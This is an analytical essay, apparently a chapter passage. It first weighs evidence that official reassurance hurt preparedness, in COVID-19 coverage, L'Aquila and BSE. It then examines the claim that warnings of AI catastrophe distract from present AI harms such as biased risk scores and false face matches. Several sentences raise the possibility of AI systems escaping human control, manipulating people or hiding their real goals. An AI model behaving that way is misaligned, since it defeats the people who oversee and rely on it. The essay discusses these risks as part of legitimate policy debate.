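Someone who came across a single article about flu in the Washington Post may have been much less affected than Hannity's regular viewers, who heard from him night after night. Many people also seem to treat opinion programmes like his as a source of facts. In an experiment in December 2020, Bursztyn's team offered viewers a reward for guessing a statistic correctly and let them watch one clip first. Three-quarters of the Fox viewers and 60% of viewers of its liberal rival MSNBC chose an opinion programme over a news programme, and raising the reward from $10 to $100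 made no difference. The team didn't test newspaper articles comparing the virus to flu, or warnings about racism. They also didn't try to settle whether Hannity's statements were unreasonable at the time, and they use "misinformation" to mean only statements that turned out to be false.

### Other evidence from Fox and from Brazil

Three other teams studied Fox News as a whole, using its channel number as their instrument: Simonov, Sacher and colleagues, in *The Persuasive Effect of Fox News* (2022); Ash, Galletta and colleagues, in *The Effect of Fox News on Health Behavior during COVID-19* (2023); and Ananyev, Poyker and Tian, in *The safest time to fly* (2021). ProMarket's *The Persuasive Effect of Fox News* (2020) explains that people watch a channel more if it has a low number, and that cable companies originally assigned the numbers more or less at random. So if people in places where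 Fox has a low number took fewer precautions, Fox is a likely cause.

| Study | Difference in exposure to Fox | Behaviour | Deaths |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simonov and colleagues | 10% more viewing in a zip code | Compliance with staying at home lower by 0.76 percentage points | No estimate |
| Ash and colleagues | About 11 more minutes a week for the average household | 3.5 more minutes a day away from home, and less spending on masks, hand sanitizer and similar goods | No statistically significant effect |
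| Ananyev and colleagues | One standard deviation in channel position | Distance travelled fell by 0.5 percentage points less | About 2% more by the end of March |

All three teams found that Fox made people less cautious, but the effects are small and the evidence on deaths is mixed. The estimates by Ash and colleagues suggest that Fox increased infections and deaths, but they are too imprecise to rule out no effect. Ananyev and colleagues criticize the other two papers for relying on phone records from one company, which oversampled thinly populated areas, and on channel numbers from 2015 or 2016, after Fox had begun lobbying for better positions. They used channel numbers from 2005 and two other sources of location data, and still found an effect on travel.

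The channel number has a further weakness as an instrument. People in places where Fox has a low number have watched more of it for years, so they may have been less cautious because of a long-standing distrust of scientists rather than what Fox said about the virus. Ash and colleagues surveyed 1,480 people to check this. Hannity's viewers reported much less social distancing than people who didn't watch him, while Carlson's viewers did not, and the pattern was the same among Republicans alone. This suggests the hosts' statements about the virus mattered, though a survey can't rule out that cautious people chose Carlson.

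In the same survey, Fox viewers were 22 percentage points more likely than others to want the government to put the economy ahead of public health. This is a little evidence about political support, but it is only a correlation, and it concerns restrictions during a pandemic, not spending to prepare for one.

Brazil's president, Jair Bolsonaro, went much further than playing down the virus. On 15 March 2020 he joined a crowd of demonstrators, bumping fists and taking selfies. On 24 March, in a broadcast that every television and radio station had to carry, he attacked local restrictions and said that for him the disease would be a "little flu". *More than Words* (Ajzenman, Cavalcanti and Da Mata, 2021) used data from about 60 million phones to measure how many stayed within 450 metres of home. After the two events, social distancing fell immediately in towns that had voted for Bolsonaro,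 compared with other towns, and stayed lower for at least a week. The two groups of towns had not diverged in this way before. People in the pro-Bolsonaro towns also spent more in shops, so they weren't going out only for exercise. The University of Cambridge reported a rough calculation by Cavalcanti that the broadcast led about a million more Brazilians to leave home on each of the next ten days.

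The effect on health is less certain. The 2021 version reports that cases rose after six days, which is little time for people to catch the virus, fall ill and get a test result. The abstract of the published version, Ajzenman, Cavalcanti and Da Mata (2023), mentions social distancing and card spending but not cases. Bolsonaro was also a head of state urging people to resume normal life against the advice of his own health minister, so these findings are a poor guide to the effect of an official who says "the risk is low at this time."

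### Reassuring people to prevent panic

Officials often reassure people because they fear panic. The risk communication expert Peter Sandman thinks this fear is usually misplaced. In *Four COVID-19 Emails to Four Journalists*, from late February, Sandman (2020) defined panic as doing something harmful because you are too upset to think straight. Queuing for masks or reading about the virus didn't count. He thought officials were mistaking people's intense interest in a new danger for hysteria.

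Sandman describes two ways too much reassurance does harm. It makes people who are already worried feel patronized and stop trusting whoever is trying to calm them. It also keeps people who aren't yet worried from having what he calls the "adjustment reaction", the unpleasant moment of realizing the danger is real, which they have to get through before they can prepare. In a 25 January email included in *Wuhan Coronavirus*, Sandman (2020) considered a remark much like Bob Herman's in Axios about people who had skipped their flu shot. He was willing to bet that it would make people more anxious and no more likely to get the shot.

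Only the second of these effects supports premise 3. A worried person who distrusts the reassurance may well prepare anyway. People who believe it are the ones who prepare less. This fits the evidence from Fox and Brazil, where the effects appeared among people who watched or supported the person giving the reassurance.

Sandman advises erring on the side of alarm. He tells clients to work out the likeliest outcome and the worst one that isn't extremely unlikely, give the two about equal attention, and make clear which is which. They should also stress how uncertain they are and mention that the danger may come to nothing. He believes, from decades of consulting rather than from experiments, that people forgive an excessive warning more readily than a false reassurance. Research on false alarms is less encouraging. His advice was also hard to follow at the time. In the email of 25 January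 he thought the main task in the United States was to calm people who were overreacting, but twelve days later he added a note saying that preparing the public was now far more important.

Disaster researchers largely agree with him about panic. In *Panic: Myth or Reality?* (2002), the sociologist Lee Clarke reviewed about five decades of research and concluded that people in disasters rarely lose control and often help each other. When eleven people died in a crush outside a rock concert in Cincinnati in 1979, newspapers described a stampede. The sociologist Norris Johnson studied the witnesses' statements and found that many people in the crowd had tried to help those around them.

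Most of this research concerns sudden physical dangers that are over in minutes or hours. In a pandemic people have weeks to react, and they can do harm without panicking. A family that buys a hundred masks may be acting sensibly for itself while leaving a hospital short of them. Officials therefore have some reason to consider shortages when they issue a warning, but they can ask people not to buy masks without telling them there is nothing to fear.

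Reassurance may have contributed to deaths in the Italian city of L'Aquila. Small earthquakes had shaken the city for months when a government commission on major risks met there on 31 March 2009. Shortly before the meeting, Bernardo De Bernardinis, deputy head of Italy's civil protection agency, told a television interviewer that the situation was favourable because the tremors were releasing energy. Seismologists don't accept that small tremors make a large one less likely. De Bernardinis also agreed when the interviewer suggested that people should relax with a glass of wine. Six days later, an earthquake killed more than 300 people.

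This case offers unusually direct evidence for premise 3. Many families in L'Aquila used to leave the house after a tremor and spend the night outside. Relatives of some of the dead testified that after the official statements their families stayed indoors, despite two tremors in the hours before the earthquake. In 2012 a court convicted De Bernardinis and six scientists of manslaughter and sentenced each to six years in prison. An appeal court acquitted the scientists in 2014 and cut De Bernardinis's sentence to two years, suspended. Italy's highest court upheld both decisions in November 2015. The courts thus distinguished scientists who had discussed an uncertain risk from an official who had told the public not to worry. Still, the testimony came from grieving relatives recalling other people's reasons for staying indoors, and a judgment about particular households doesn't show how many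 people in the city did the same.

British governments reassured people about beef for much longer. Bovine spongiform encephalopathy (BSE), a fatal brain disease of cattle, appeared in Britain in the mid-1980s. In 1989 a scientific working party judged the risk to humans remote, but said the consequences would be extremely serious if it was wrong. Ministers repeated the reassurance far more often than the warning. In May 1990 the agriculture minister, John Gummer, offered his four-year-old daughter a beefburger in front of the cameras. On 20 March 1996 the government announced that BSE had probably caused a fatal brain disease in people. That disease has killed 178 people in the United Kingdom.

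A public inquiry under the judge Lord Phillips reported in October 2000. It found that the government had not lied, because ministers and officials sincerely believed the risk was remote. But it called their "campaign of reassurance" a mistake, driven by fear of an overreaction, and said people felt betrayed when they learned the truth. The government had taken precautions, including a 1989 ban on using the riskiest parts of cattle in human food. The inquiry found that people carried out such measures less rigorously because many didn't believe that BSE threatened human life.

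This finding is about official preparation, which the studies of television viewers don't cover. It doesn't show that the public statements caused the lax enforcement, since both could have come from a belief that the risk was remote. But a government that keeps saying beef is safe makes it harder for its inspectors to see why they should be strict about removing every spinal cord. Better enforcement couldn't have saved everyone, because people had been eating infected beef before anyone knew the disease existed.

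### Tests, masks and budgets

Much of the American failure to prepare for the coronavirus had causes other than reassuring headlines and complacent readers. The CDC sent test kits to state laboratories in early February, but many couldn't get them to work, and regulators didn't make it easier for other laboratories to use their own tests until 29 February.

The test failure probably caused some of the reassurance. On 28 February Nancy Messonnier of the CDC said that the risk was low in places without a positive test. Sandman (2020), in *CDC's Public Communication about COVID-19*, points out that most places had tested nobody and so could not have had a positive result. Health officials around the country had been telling him for days that they were almost certain the virus was spreading locally. So when reassurance and poor preparation occur together, the poor preparation may have led to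 the reassurance by hiding the danger.

Masks were scarce because of decisions made years earlier. The federal government had handed out much of its emergency stock during the 2009 flu pandemic and hadn't fully replaced it. In early March 2020 the US health department estimated that the stockpile held about 1% of the 3.5 billion masks the country might need in a year-long pandemic. Health departments were short of staff, too. At least 38,000 state and local public health jobs had disappeared since the 2008 recession. KFF Health News and the Associated Press calculated in July 2020 that spending per person had fallen since 2010 by 16% at state health departments and 18% at local ones.

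No article published in January 2020 could have caused those cuts. Years of earlier reassurance may have caused them by persuading people that pandemics weren't worth worrying about, but there is a simpler explanation. The political scientists Andrew Healy and Neil Malhotra found in *Myopic Voters and Natural Disaster Policy* (2009) that American voters reward the president's party for spending on relief after a disaster but not for spending on preparation, even though, by the researchers' estimate, a dollar of preparation prevents about $15 of later damage. Politicians who respond to those incentives will spend too little on preparation even if nobody tells the public not to worry.

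With few masks and broken tests, officials in February had all the more reason to order supplies early and tell people what was coming, so the shortages don't excuse what they did. Sandman says that the federal government, most state and local governments and the CDC underreacted for about six weeks, and he blames much of this on the president. The CDC answers to the health secretary, who answers to the president, and presidents have pushed it both to raise alarm and to play it down. Sandman thinks that during the Zika outbreak of 2016 the White House demanded more alarm than most CDC experts thought justified, and that the country wasted money on precautions in states where the virus never spread. In 2020 the pressure was towards calm. After Messonnier's warning of 25 February, the stock market fell and Trump was furious. She gave her last press briefing on the coronavirus on 10 March.

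Here premise 3 looks strong, because the man playing down the danger was in charge of the agencies that had to prepare for it. There is also some evidence from the states. Bursztyn and colleagues cite research by Christopher Adolph and others, who found that Republican governors, and governors of states with more Trump supporters, were slower to close schools and businesses and to tell people to stay at home. These governors may have been following the president, their voters or their own views about government, but it is much harder to argue that they were following newspaper columns about flu.

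Delays of this kind could be deadly. Bursztyn and colleagues also cite a model by Sen Pei and others, which estimated that about half of early American deaths would not have happened if social distancing and stay-at-home orders had begun one week earlier. The estimate depends on the model's assumptions, but a week matters when infections are doubling every few days. However, the estimate is for measures covering whole populations. If some readers of a reassuring article began washing their hands a few days late, the harm would have been far smaller, and nobody has measured it.

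## The charge that talk of AI catastrophe distracts from present harms

Many people who object to warnings about AI catastrophe want the public to worry more about AI, specifically about the damage it is already doing. Their complaint, the distraction charge, is several years older than ChatGPT and was at first mainly about discrimination.

### Crawford's complaint in 2016

Kate Crawford, who studies the social effects of AI, made the charge in a June 2016 New York Times article, *Artificial Intelligence's White Guy Problem*. By then, warnings from Elon Musk and the philosopher Nick Bostrom about machines smarter than people had attracted millions of dollars and many conferences. Crawford called this worry "a distraction from the very real problems" with AI, such as sexism and racism in the software that companies used to categorize people and advertise to them. In a passage that Boing Boing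 reproduced, she argued that the loudest voices were affluent white men, for whom an all-powerful machine was perhaps the biggest threat, but that for people who already faced bias, "the threats are here".

That October, Crawford and Calo (2016) argued more narrowly in Nature that fears about the future were distracting researchers from systems already in use. Hospitals, courts, lenders and employers were adopting AI, but nobody had agreed on how to measure its effects on people over time. A program that predicted complications from pneumonia worked well for most patients but advised doctors to send people with asthma home, although they are at high risk. The program had learned from records of patients who needed further care, and people with asthma rarely appeared in those records because the hospital had always sent them straight to intensive care. Anyone who checked only how often the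 program was right would have missed the mistake.

These examples show that AI was doing harm and that too few people were studying it, but they don't show that fear of superintelligence was the reason. Hospitals and courts may have skipped such studies because they cost money and no law required them.

### Two racial harms

Crawford and Calo also cited a May 2016 investigation by the news organization ProPublica. Many American judges see a score from a computer program that estimates how likely a defendant is to commit another crime. ProPublica compared the scores of several thousand people arrested in Broward County, Florida, with their records over the next two years. Among people with no new offence on record, the program had rated about 45% of Black defendants as higher risk, compared with 23% of white defendants.

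The program's developer replied that a high score meant much the same for everyone, since roughly six in ten people with such scores went on to reoffend, whatever their race. Both sides' calculations were correct. For example, a program might flag 50 out of 100 people in one group and 20 out of 100 in another. In both groups, 60% of the people it flags are later arrested, and so are 20% of the people it doesn't flag. In the first group, 60 people are never arrested again, and the program flagged 20 of them, or 33%. In the second, it flagged 8 of the 72 who are never arrested again, or 11%. Researchers soon proved that, unless its predictions are perfect, a score can't have equal error rates and also mean the same thing for both groups when one group has a higher rearrest rate.

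So the developer had to choose between two kinds of fairness, and a judge who relies on the score accepts that choice, often without knowing it. The arrest records may also be unfair. If police arrest Black people more often than others for the same behaviour, a program that predicts arrests accurately will still exaggerate how dangerous Black people are.

Facial recognition has done more direct harm. In January 2020 police in Detroit arrested Robert Williams, a Black man, outside his home in front of his wife and daughters. A program had matched his driving licence photo to a blurry image of a shoplifter, and he spent about 30 hours in custody for a theft he had nothing to do with. In June 2024 the city agreed to pay him $300,000, and its police agreed not to arrest anyone based on a face match alone. By January 2025 the Washington Post had counted at least eight Americans wrongly arrested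 after a false match. The true number is probably higher, because police often don't tell defendants that they were identified using facial recognition.

Tests by the US National Institute of Standards and Technology in 2019 help explain why the victims are so often Black. Many of the face recognition programs it tested were 10 to 100 times as likely to confuse two African American or Asian people as two white people. The best programs have improved since, but police still supply blurry images and decide how much to trust the result.

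Newer systems are also biased. In *AI generates covertly racist decisions about people based on their dialect*, Hofmann, Kalluri and colleagues (2024) gave language models short texts in African American English and in standard American English, and asked them to judge the writers in imaginary criminal trials. The models were more likely to convict the writers who used African American English and to sentence them to death. Because the trials were imaginary, the results are evidence of bias but not yet of present harm.

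The distraction charge must be that talk of AI catastrophe slows down the people who would otherwise remedy present harms. Such talk can't have caused those harms, because courts were using risk scores and police had arrested Williams well before AI catastrophe became front-page news in 2023.

### From the pause letter to 2025

In March 2023 the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with extreme risks, published its letter calling for a pause in training the most powerful AI systems. Three days later the researchers behind "Stochastic Parrots", a 2021 paper on the dangers of large language models, replied through DAIR. They agreed with some of the letter's recommendations, such as marking AI-generated media so people can recognize it. But they thought phrases like "powerful digital minds" encouraged people to blame machines for what companies do. They wanted companies to disclose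 what data they train their systems on and to answer for what the systems produce. Margaret Mitchell, one of the paper's authors, said in Reuters' *AI experts disown Musk-backed campaign citing their research*, "Ignoring active harms right now is a privilege that some of us don't have."

Others soon made similar criticisms. The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor agreed in *A misleading open letter about sci-fi AI dangers ignores the real risks* that misinformation, lost jobs and safety were risks, "but not in the way the letter implies". In May the AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton left Google to warn that AI might learn to destroy humanity. Meredith Whittaker, president of the foundation behind the messaging app Signal, told Fast Company in *Researcher Meredith Whittaker says AI’s biggest risk isn’t ‘consciousness’* that this kind of alarm distracted from more pressing threats.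 The Oxford Internet Institute's *No need to wait for the future* called the focus on imagined long-term risks a disservice to people AI was already affecting.

At the end of May 2023, hundreds of scientists and executives signed the statement ranking extinction from AI with pandemics and nuclear war. A month later, Nature published the editorial *Stop talking about tomorrow’s AI doomsday when AI poses risks today*. It claimed that doomsday talk encourages countries to race to build AI, which brings in investment and weakens the case for regulating the industry. It also claimed that such talk lets a narrow group of executives and technologists dominate the debate. Price and Connelly faulted the editorial for ignoring the consequences of being wrong. In Scientific American, Hanna and Bender accused company laboratories of using "pseudoscientific research reports" to turn regulators' attention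 to imaginary scenarios. In their view, the voluntary promises AI companies made to the White House that summer hinted at theoretical apocalypses instead of dealing with real dangers.

BMJ's *Beyond the robot apocalypse* (2024) described the distraction as an effect of contrast, in which serious harms such as loss of privacy or a biased algorithm look trivial next to the end of humanity. This is a claim about how ordinary people judge risks, so its truth doesn't depend on what companies want.

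By 2025 critics were talking less about discrimination and more about power. In February Whittaker told a summit in Paris that a few companies' control of AI was a "pretty profound threat" to online privacy, according to The Irish Times' *Rapid growth of AI poses 'profound' threat to privacy* (2025). El Louadi (2025), in *Humanity in the Age of AI*, quotes her as telling the Web Summit in Lisbon that November that AI is "already killing us today". He says she blamed job losses, spying, false information and the growing power of a few companies. The quotation's wording comes from his article, but it fits what she had been saying since 2023. El Louadi calls existential risk an "ideological distraction" from these harms. He still lists bias among present harms, but he thinks the real danger is a few companies' control of data and computing power.

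His case depends heavily on AI catastrophe being speculative. He argued that AI had been improving smoothly, with no sudden acceleration, though he accepted that data up to 2025 couldn't rule out a later one. Smooth progress is limited reassurance, because steady improvement could also produce systems that people can't control.

Many critics also blame longtermism, which AlgorithmWatch's *Engaging with Long term AI Risk Narratives* (2025) defines as the idea that effects on the far future should dominate present concerns, such as building a hospital. Their objection is a good one against anyone who would neglect sick people today for the sake of trillions who might live later. But someone who expects a catastrophe within ten years can worry about it without being a longtermist, because most of the victims would be people alive now.

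### News space, money, lawmakers' time and company interests

The critics blame several different things for the neglect of present harms, and evidence about one doesn't settle the others.

Nature's editorial complained that debates about biased decisions on welfare, medical care and asylum were getting too little attention. That is partly a claim about news coverage, and editors can take space from other subjects if readers become more interested in AI. Research money is harder to expand, because a grant spent on one project can't fund another. When Crawford and Calo asked governments, foundations and companies to fund more research on AI's social effects, they were competing with other applicants, including people who study superintelligence.

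Richards and his co-authors argue in Noema that governments can pass only so many laws a year and that academics can't consider every risk at once. They compare rogue AI to an asteroid strike, a real danger on which governments spend relatively little because it is improbable. They also point out that rules written for one danger can hinder efforts against another. For example, banning the open release of AI models and training data might help keep a dangerous system under control, but it could also make it harder for outsiders to examine AI systems for bias and leave the technology in the hands of a few companies.

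Lawmakers with unlimited time would still have to decide whether to publish a model or restrict access to it, so this last problem isn't really one of distraction. It is also one of the better reasons for the two camps to keep arguing. The authors object to making the prevention of extinction a global priority on a level with pandemics, but they don't want research on existential risk to stop. They think some of it, such as work on detecting manipulative behaviour by AI systems, would be useful soon.

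A separate argument is that warnings of catastrophe can serve AI companies' interests. An executive who warns that the next product could destroy the world is also telling investors that it will be extremely powerful. Warnings can also support rules that limit competition. The Conversation's *No, AI probably won’t kill us all* recounts that Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, suggested that the US government license companies to train AI models. Emad Mostaque, who then ran a rival company, called licences "a kinda moat", because they would make it harder for smaller competitors to enter the business. Altman could sincerely fear AI and still propose the remedy that suits his company.

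### The argument premise by premise

In *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk*, Swoboda and colleagues turn the charge into an argument with two premises:

1. Talk of existential risk increases hype and investment, lets technology executives dominate policy discussions while they call for self-regulation, allows companies to frame public debate around future risks, and leads politicians to legislate for future AI.
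2. If it has these effects, it distracts from addressing the harm that AI does today.

The conclusion follows if both are true. The table summarizes their answers on whether each effect happens, whether talk of extinction causes it, and whether it would take anything away from present harms.

| Claimed effect | Does it happen? | Does talk of extinction cause it? | Would it distract? |
|---|---|---|---|
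| More hype and investment | Yes. Funding for generative AI rose nearly eightfold from 2022, to $25.2 billion | There is no evidence of this, and ChatGPT is a simpler explanation | Not necessarily, since investors could also fund work on present harms |
| Executives dominate policy debate | Partly. Academics, politicians and others also signed the extinction statement | Probably not, because executives were already rich and powerful | Self-regulation could distract, but talk of extinction strengthens the case for real regulation |
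| Companies frame debate around future risks | There is little evidence. In 2024 Google took an image generator offline over inaccurate and biased pictures | Doubtful. OpenAI whistleblowers alleged that the company had stopped staff from warning regulators | Somewhat, if companies also play down present harms |
| Politicians legislate for future AI | Not much. California's governor signed bills on deepfakes | Doubtful. He vetoed a bill on catastrophic risks | It could in principle |

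The answer about investment is the most convincing. Investors had an obvious reason to put money into generative AI after ChatGPT, and it's hard to believe that many needed an extinction warning to persuade them. The OpenAI allegation is weaker evidence than it looks, because a company could advertise a vague future danger while trying to hide specific faults in the product it sells now.

The two political examples don't prove much either. Google's image generator embarrassed the company in front of millions of people, which gave it a strong reason to react quickly. Someone who loses a welfare payment because of a biased algorithm may never find out why, and their case doesn't threaten a brand in the same way. The governor's veto of the California bill shows only that warnings about catastrophe failed to produce that law. Legislators had still spent months on it.

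Another problem is that the argument's first premise lists four effects as if critics needed all of them, when one could be enough. If companies did use future risks to avoid questions about present ones, the critics' charge could hold even if investment had not gone up.

Swoboda and colleagues argue that even if all four effects are real, distraction doesn't necessarily follow, because attention isn't always fixed. They concede that there may be some trade-offs. For example, removing racist material from training data might reduce bias but do nothing to prevent extinction. They conclude that the charge is largely unsupported, which is fair, but a shortage of evidence for distraction doesn't prove that none has occurred.

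The philosopher David Thorstad is more sympathetic to the charge. Swoboda and colleagues summarize his 2024 post *Harms (Part 1: Distraction)* as arguing that technology companies use talk of existential risk to look concerned about safety and so escape pressure over the harm they are doing now. Political leaders, he argues, can use it to divert attention from their own failures. He also thinks such talk makes an AI arms race between countries more dangerous, and that people worried about extinction have repeatedly promoted policies at the expense of addressing present harms.

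This version is harder to refute. Thorstad says only that executives find talk of extinction useful, which can be true even though they may well have been powerful long before anyone talked about it. To test his claim, someone would have to check how often companies and ministers change the subject to the future when reporters or legislators ask them about a present harm. Thorstad's post belongs to a series on the harms of efforts to reduce existential risk, which also covers surveillance and delayed technology. He accepts that these efforts have important benefits, and he counts distraction among their harms without treating it as a reason to think the danger is imaginary.

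### When worries compete

In 2021 the economist Daron Acemoglu wrote in the Washington Post that people should recognize the harm AI was already doing and "stop worrying about evil super-intelligence". Scott Alexander replied in *Contra Acemoglu On...Oh God, We're Doing This Again, Aren't We?* that harm now is no evidence against greater harm later. Hurricanes and wildfires today don't make it less likely that climate change will cause famine in 2100.

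Some readers thought Acemoglu meant something more reasonable, that the public has only so much interest in AI and should direct it to the nearer problems. Alexander responded to this reading in *When Does Worrying About Things Trade Off Against Worrying About Other Things?* In economics, two goods are substitutes if having more of one makes people want less of the other, as with tea and coffee, and complements if it makes them want more, as with printers and ink. Alexander applied this distinction to worries. Worries about police brutality and about police faking evidence are probably complements, because both make people distrust the police. Worries about obstruction in Congress and about new coronavirus variants abroad hardly affect each other. The distraction charge requires worries about AI catastrophe and about AI's present harms to be substitutes, and Alexander could think of almost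 no other pair that people describe that way. He wrote that nobody says we should stop worrying about pandemic preparedness and worry instead about people dying of ordinary diseases like pneumonia.

It is surprising that he wrote this in July 2021, because eighteen months earlier doctors and newspapers across the United States had been making the same kind of argument, telling people to stop worrying about the coronavirus and worry about flu. AI isn't the special case he took it for, but his explanation of why people argue this way is much more convincing. He suspected that they attack a rival cause only when they think it silly, because then they can call for defunding it without feeling that anything would be lost. That fits William Schaffner, who called the risk from the coronavirus trivial and so would have seen no loss in ignoring it.

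Alexander is most persuasive about money. In 2021 much of the funding for research on long-term AI risk came from people like Elon Musk and groups like the Long-Term Future Fund. If the fund gave up on AI, he argued, it would probably spend the money on preventing nuclear war or pandemics, not on algorithmic bias, so cutting research on long-term risk wouldn't fund research on bias. His argument applies less to public money. The British government set up an AI Safety Institute in 2023, and a government that pays for research on extreme risks could quite easily have spent the same money on studying discrimination.

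Some research addresses both present harms and the risk of catastrophe. Alexander's example is work on how AI systems reach their decisions, which could reveal why a program recommends against parole, and might one day reveal whether a more powerful system is hiding its real goals. The pneumonia program would also be a good subject for this work, because it had learned something its designers never intended and nobody could tell from its usual performance.

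The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz goes further and thinks the two worries usually reinforce each other. He argues that hearing about a new danger from AI is unlikely to make people less afraid of the others, as a 2025 survey experiment he was commenting on had found. He accepts that limited budgets force choices, and that some fixes for today's systems won't work on stronger ones. Otherwise, he thinks most measures against one kind of harm are neutral or helpful for the other.

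Narayanan now holds a similar view. Two years after criticizing the pause letter, he said publicly that he had been wrong about distraction. He thought that talk of catastrophe had not diverted either individual people's opinions or the groups that lobby governments away from present harms. He said President Biden's 2023 order on AI was the first of many cases in which the safety and ethics camps had benefited from each other's efforts, although they were generally unwilling to work together. This is one observer's judgment, but he had nothing obvious to gain by changing his mind.

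None of these replies quite answers Whittaker, whose complaint is partly about fairness. In an interview quoted in Belshaw's *Meredith Whittaker on AI doomerism*, she said that low-wage workers, Black people, women and disabled people were already at risk from AI. If the world acts only when AI threatens "the most privileged person in the entire world", it has decided that the others didn't matter until then. Crawford had suggested something similar in 2016. The complaint would still apply if attention to present harms doubled but governments treated a hypothetical danger to everyone as more urgent than an actual danger to poor and Black people. That would be a reason to take present harms more seriously, but it wouldn't justify taking extinction less seriously, since an AI catastrophe would also kill the people Whittaker listed.

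### What motives can and can't show

A drug company profits when people believe its drug works. That is a good reason to demand a proper trial, but it doesn't show that the drug is useless. In the same way, Altman's interest in licensing doesn't show whether AI could escape human control.

Most of the public can't assess technical arguments about AI and must rely on experts, which makes the experts' motives matter more. People have reason to trust an expert less if the warning is also an advertisement. Even disinterested experts can be unreliable. *Red teaming existential risk from AI* cites Philip Tetlock's research on forecasting for the claim that specialists tend to overestimate risks in their own field. This is a reason to give their warnings less weight, but they still deserve some.

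Speakers' motives also differ. Hinton said that he left Google so he could speak about the dangers of AI without having to consider the effect on the company, which makes it hard to dismiss his warning as advertising. Some AI companies have an interest in playing down the danger. Nick Clegg, then head of global affairs at Meta, dismissed speculation about future AI and said that present problems deserved full attention, and Aidan Gomez of Cohere has said much the same. Swoboda and colleagues point out that the tobacco and energy industries usually minimized the risks of their products. One of the paper's authors works at the Future of Life Institute, which published the pause letter. Readers are entitled to know that, but it doesn't refute the paper's argument.

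### The complaint in reverse

People who worry about present harms sometimes complain that AI safety advocates belittle them, and they have some evidence. In his first reply to Acemoglu, Alexander wrote that there was no reason to put down one kind of concern to hold up the other. He then admitted that he himself tended to "put down a lot of the narrow AI risk research" because he didn't find it convincing, and he called this hypocritical in the heading.

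Some of this was disagreement about evidence. Acemoglu had called unemployment the most ominous effect of existing AI, and Alexander cited one of Acemoglu's own papers, which had found no discernible effect on employment across whole occupations or industries. Alexander also called China's use of AI to monitor the Uyghurs "real and extremely bad". But he gave only one sentence to algorithmic bias, and it referred readers to an old book review. He stressed that he wasn't speaking for the AI safety movement and said its leaders were extremely concerned about present-day risks.

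Eliezer Yudkowsky, one of the first people to warn that AI might kill everyone, has complained that small modern issues derailed the effort to prevent this. His complaint reverses the charge that talk of catastrophe distracts from present harms. Mowshowitz makes a political version of Yudkowsky's complaint. He thinks ethics campaigns have made "safety" a dirty word among some American officials, who then won't listen to warnings about extinction.

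Both of them need the same kind of evidence as Crawford and Whittaker. It isn't enough to quote a campaign about bias and point to a neglected safety problem, just as it isn't enough to quote an extinction warning and point to a neglected case of discrimination. Not all safety researchers talk like this. In *AI Poses Doomsday Risks*, published in Time, Brauner and Chan (2023) argued that the danger of catastrophe was no reason to stop talking about present harms.

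### One hearing or one grant

Suppose a legislative committee has time to hear only one witness before it votes on a bill about AI. It can hear from a man whom police arrested because of a false face match, or from a researcher who thinks that AI systems may escape human control. If it chooses the researcher, the man doesn't get to speak. In that case, talk of catastrophe does distract from a present harm, even though attention in general can expand.

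The charge may still be false of the legislature as a whole. Perhaps the committee takes an interest in AI only because of warnings about catastrophe, and would otherwise have discussed farm subsidies. Or perhaps the researcher's testimony alarms the members into scheduling more hearings, and the man speaks at one of them. To judge the overall effect, we would need to know what the committee would have done without the warnings, which is much harder to find out than who spoke that day.

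Local losses can also add up. Ten foundations might each have one grant for research on AI and society, and each might receive a good proposal on racial bias and a slightly more exciting one on catastrophe. If they all pick the more exciting one, each has acted reasonably by its own standards, but research on bias has lost all ten grants. Several would probably choose differently if they knew of each other's plans, because the tenth project on catastrophe is likely to add less than the first one on bias. But if five of the ten foundations existed only because their donors feared extinction, bias research would have lost at most five grants to catastrophe, since the other five would never have been available to it.

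Accepting a real loss isn't necessarily a mistake. The committee may have been right to hear the researcher if the bill was about controlling powerful AI systems and the police already had rules on face matching, but it would have been wrong to do so if the bill was about policing.

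## Whether concern for one risk reduces concern for another

The distraction charge is true only if talking about AI catastrophe reduces worry about present harms, attention to them, or the resources devoted to them. Worry means how likely or serious people think a danger is, attention means what they read, search for and discuss, and resources include money and lawmakers' time. These don't always change together. Someone can stay worried about climate change for a year while hardly mentioning it, and a government can cut a budget without any change in public opinion.

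### Extinction headlines and worry about present harms

The most direct test of the charge measures how worried people are. Hoes and Gilardi (2025), in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, report three online experiments from 2024 with 10,800 people in the United States and the United Kingdom. They registered their hypotheses beforehand, which stops researchers from choosing hypotheses to fit the results.

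Each experiment had four main groups. Three of the groups each read five news headlines and the opening lines of the articles. One group read about AI as a threat to humanity, one about AI's present harms, and one about its benefits. The fourth group read nothing. ChatGPT had rewritten real headlines in the style of the New York Times so that what the groups read would differ in subject but not in tone.

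In Study 1, 3,000 Americans rated how capable AI was of causing various harms. The researchers then realized that this question might mix up how likely a harm was with how bad it would be. So in Study 2 they asked 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons to rate the likelihood of each harm within ten years and, separately, its impact if it happened. In Study 3, 4,800 Americans gave all three ratings.

In Studies 1 and 3, people who read the extinction headlines rated AI as more capable of causing a catastrophe, by about a quarter of a point on a five-point scale. The table shows how the same headlines affected ratings of present harms.

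| Rating of present harms | Study | Change after extinction headlines | P value | Adjusted P value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Capability (1 to 5) | 1 | +0.18 | below 0.01 | below 0.01 |
| Capability (1 to 5) | 3 | +0.12 | 0.02 | 0.22 |
| Capability (1 to 10) | 3 | +0.14 | 0.27 | 0.56 |
| Likelihood (1 to 10) | 2 | +0.36 | 0.03 | 0.37 |
| Likelihood (1 to 10) | 3 | +0.07 | 0.59 | 0.71 |
| Impact (1 to 10) | 2 | −0.42 | below 0.01 | 0.051 |
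| Impact (1 to 10) | 3 | +0.11 | 0.45 | 0.67 |

The P value is the chance of seeing a difference at least that large if the headlines had no effect. Hoes and Gilardi registered 69 hypotheses. If all of them were false, about three or four would still look true by luck at the usual 5% standard, so the last column corrects for the number of tests. After that correction, the only clear effect is in Study 1, where people who had read about extinction thought AI *more* capable of causing present harms.

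The drop of 0.42 in Study 2 is the critics' best result. Participants thought that present harms would matter less if they happened, which is what we would expect if biased algorithms look trivial beside the end of humanity, as the BMJ article on the "robot apocalypse" suggested. The adjusted P value of 0.051 just misses the usual standard of 0.05, but missing by so little is a poor reason to dismiss the result. Study 3 gives a better reason for doubt, because its estimate was slightly positive. Its P value implies a margin of error of about 0.3 points either way, which rules out a drop of 0.42 among the people in Study 3, but not a drop of 0.1.

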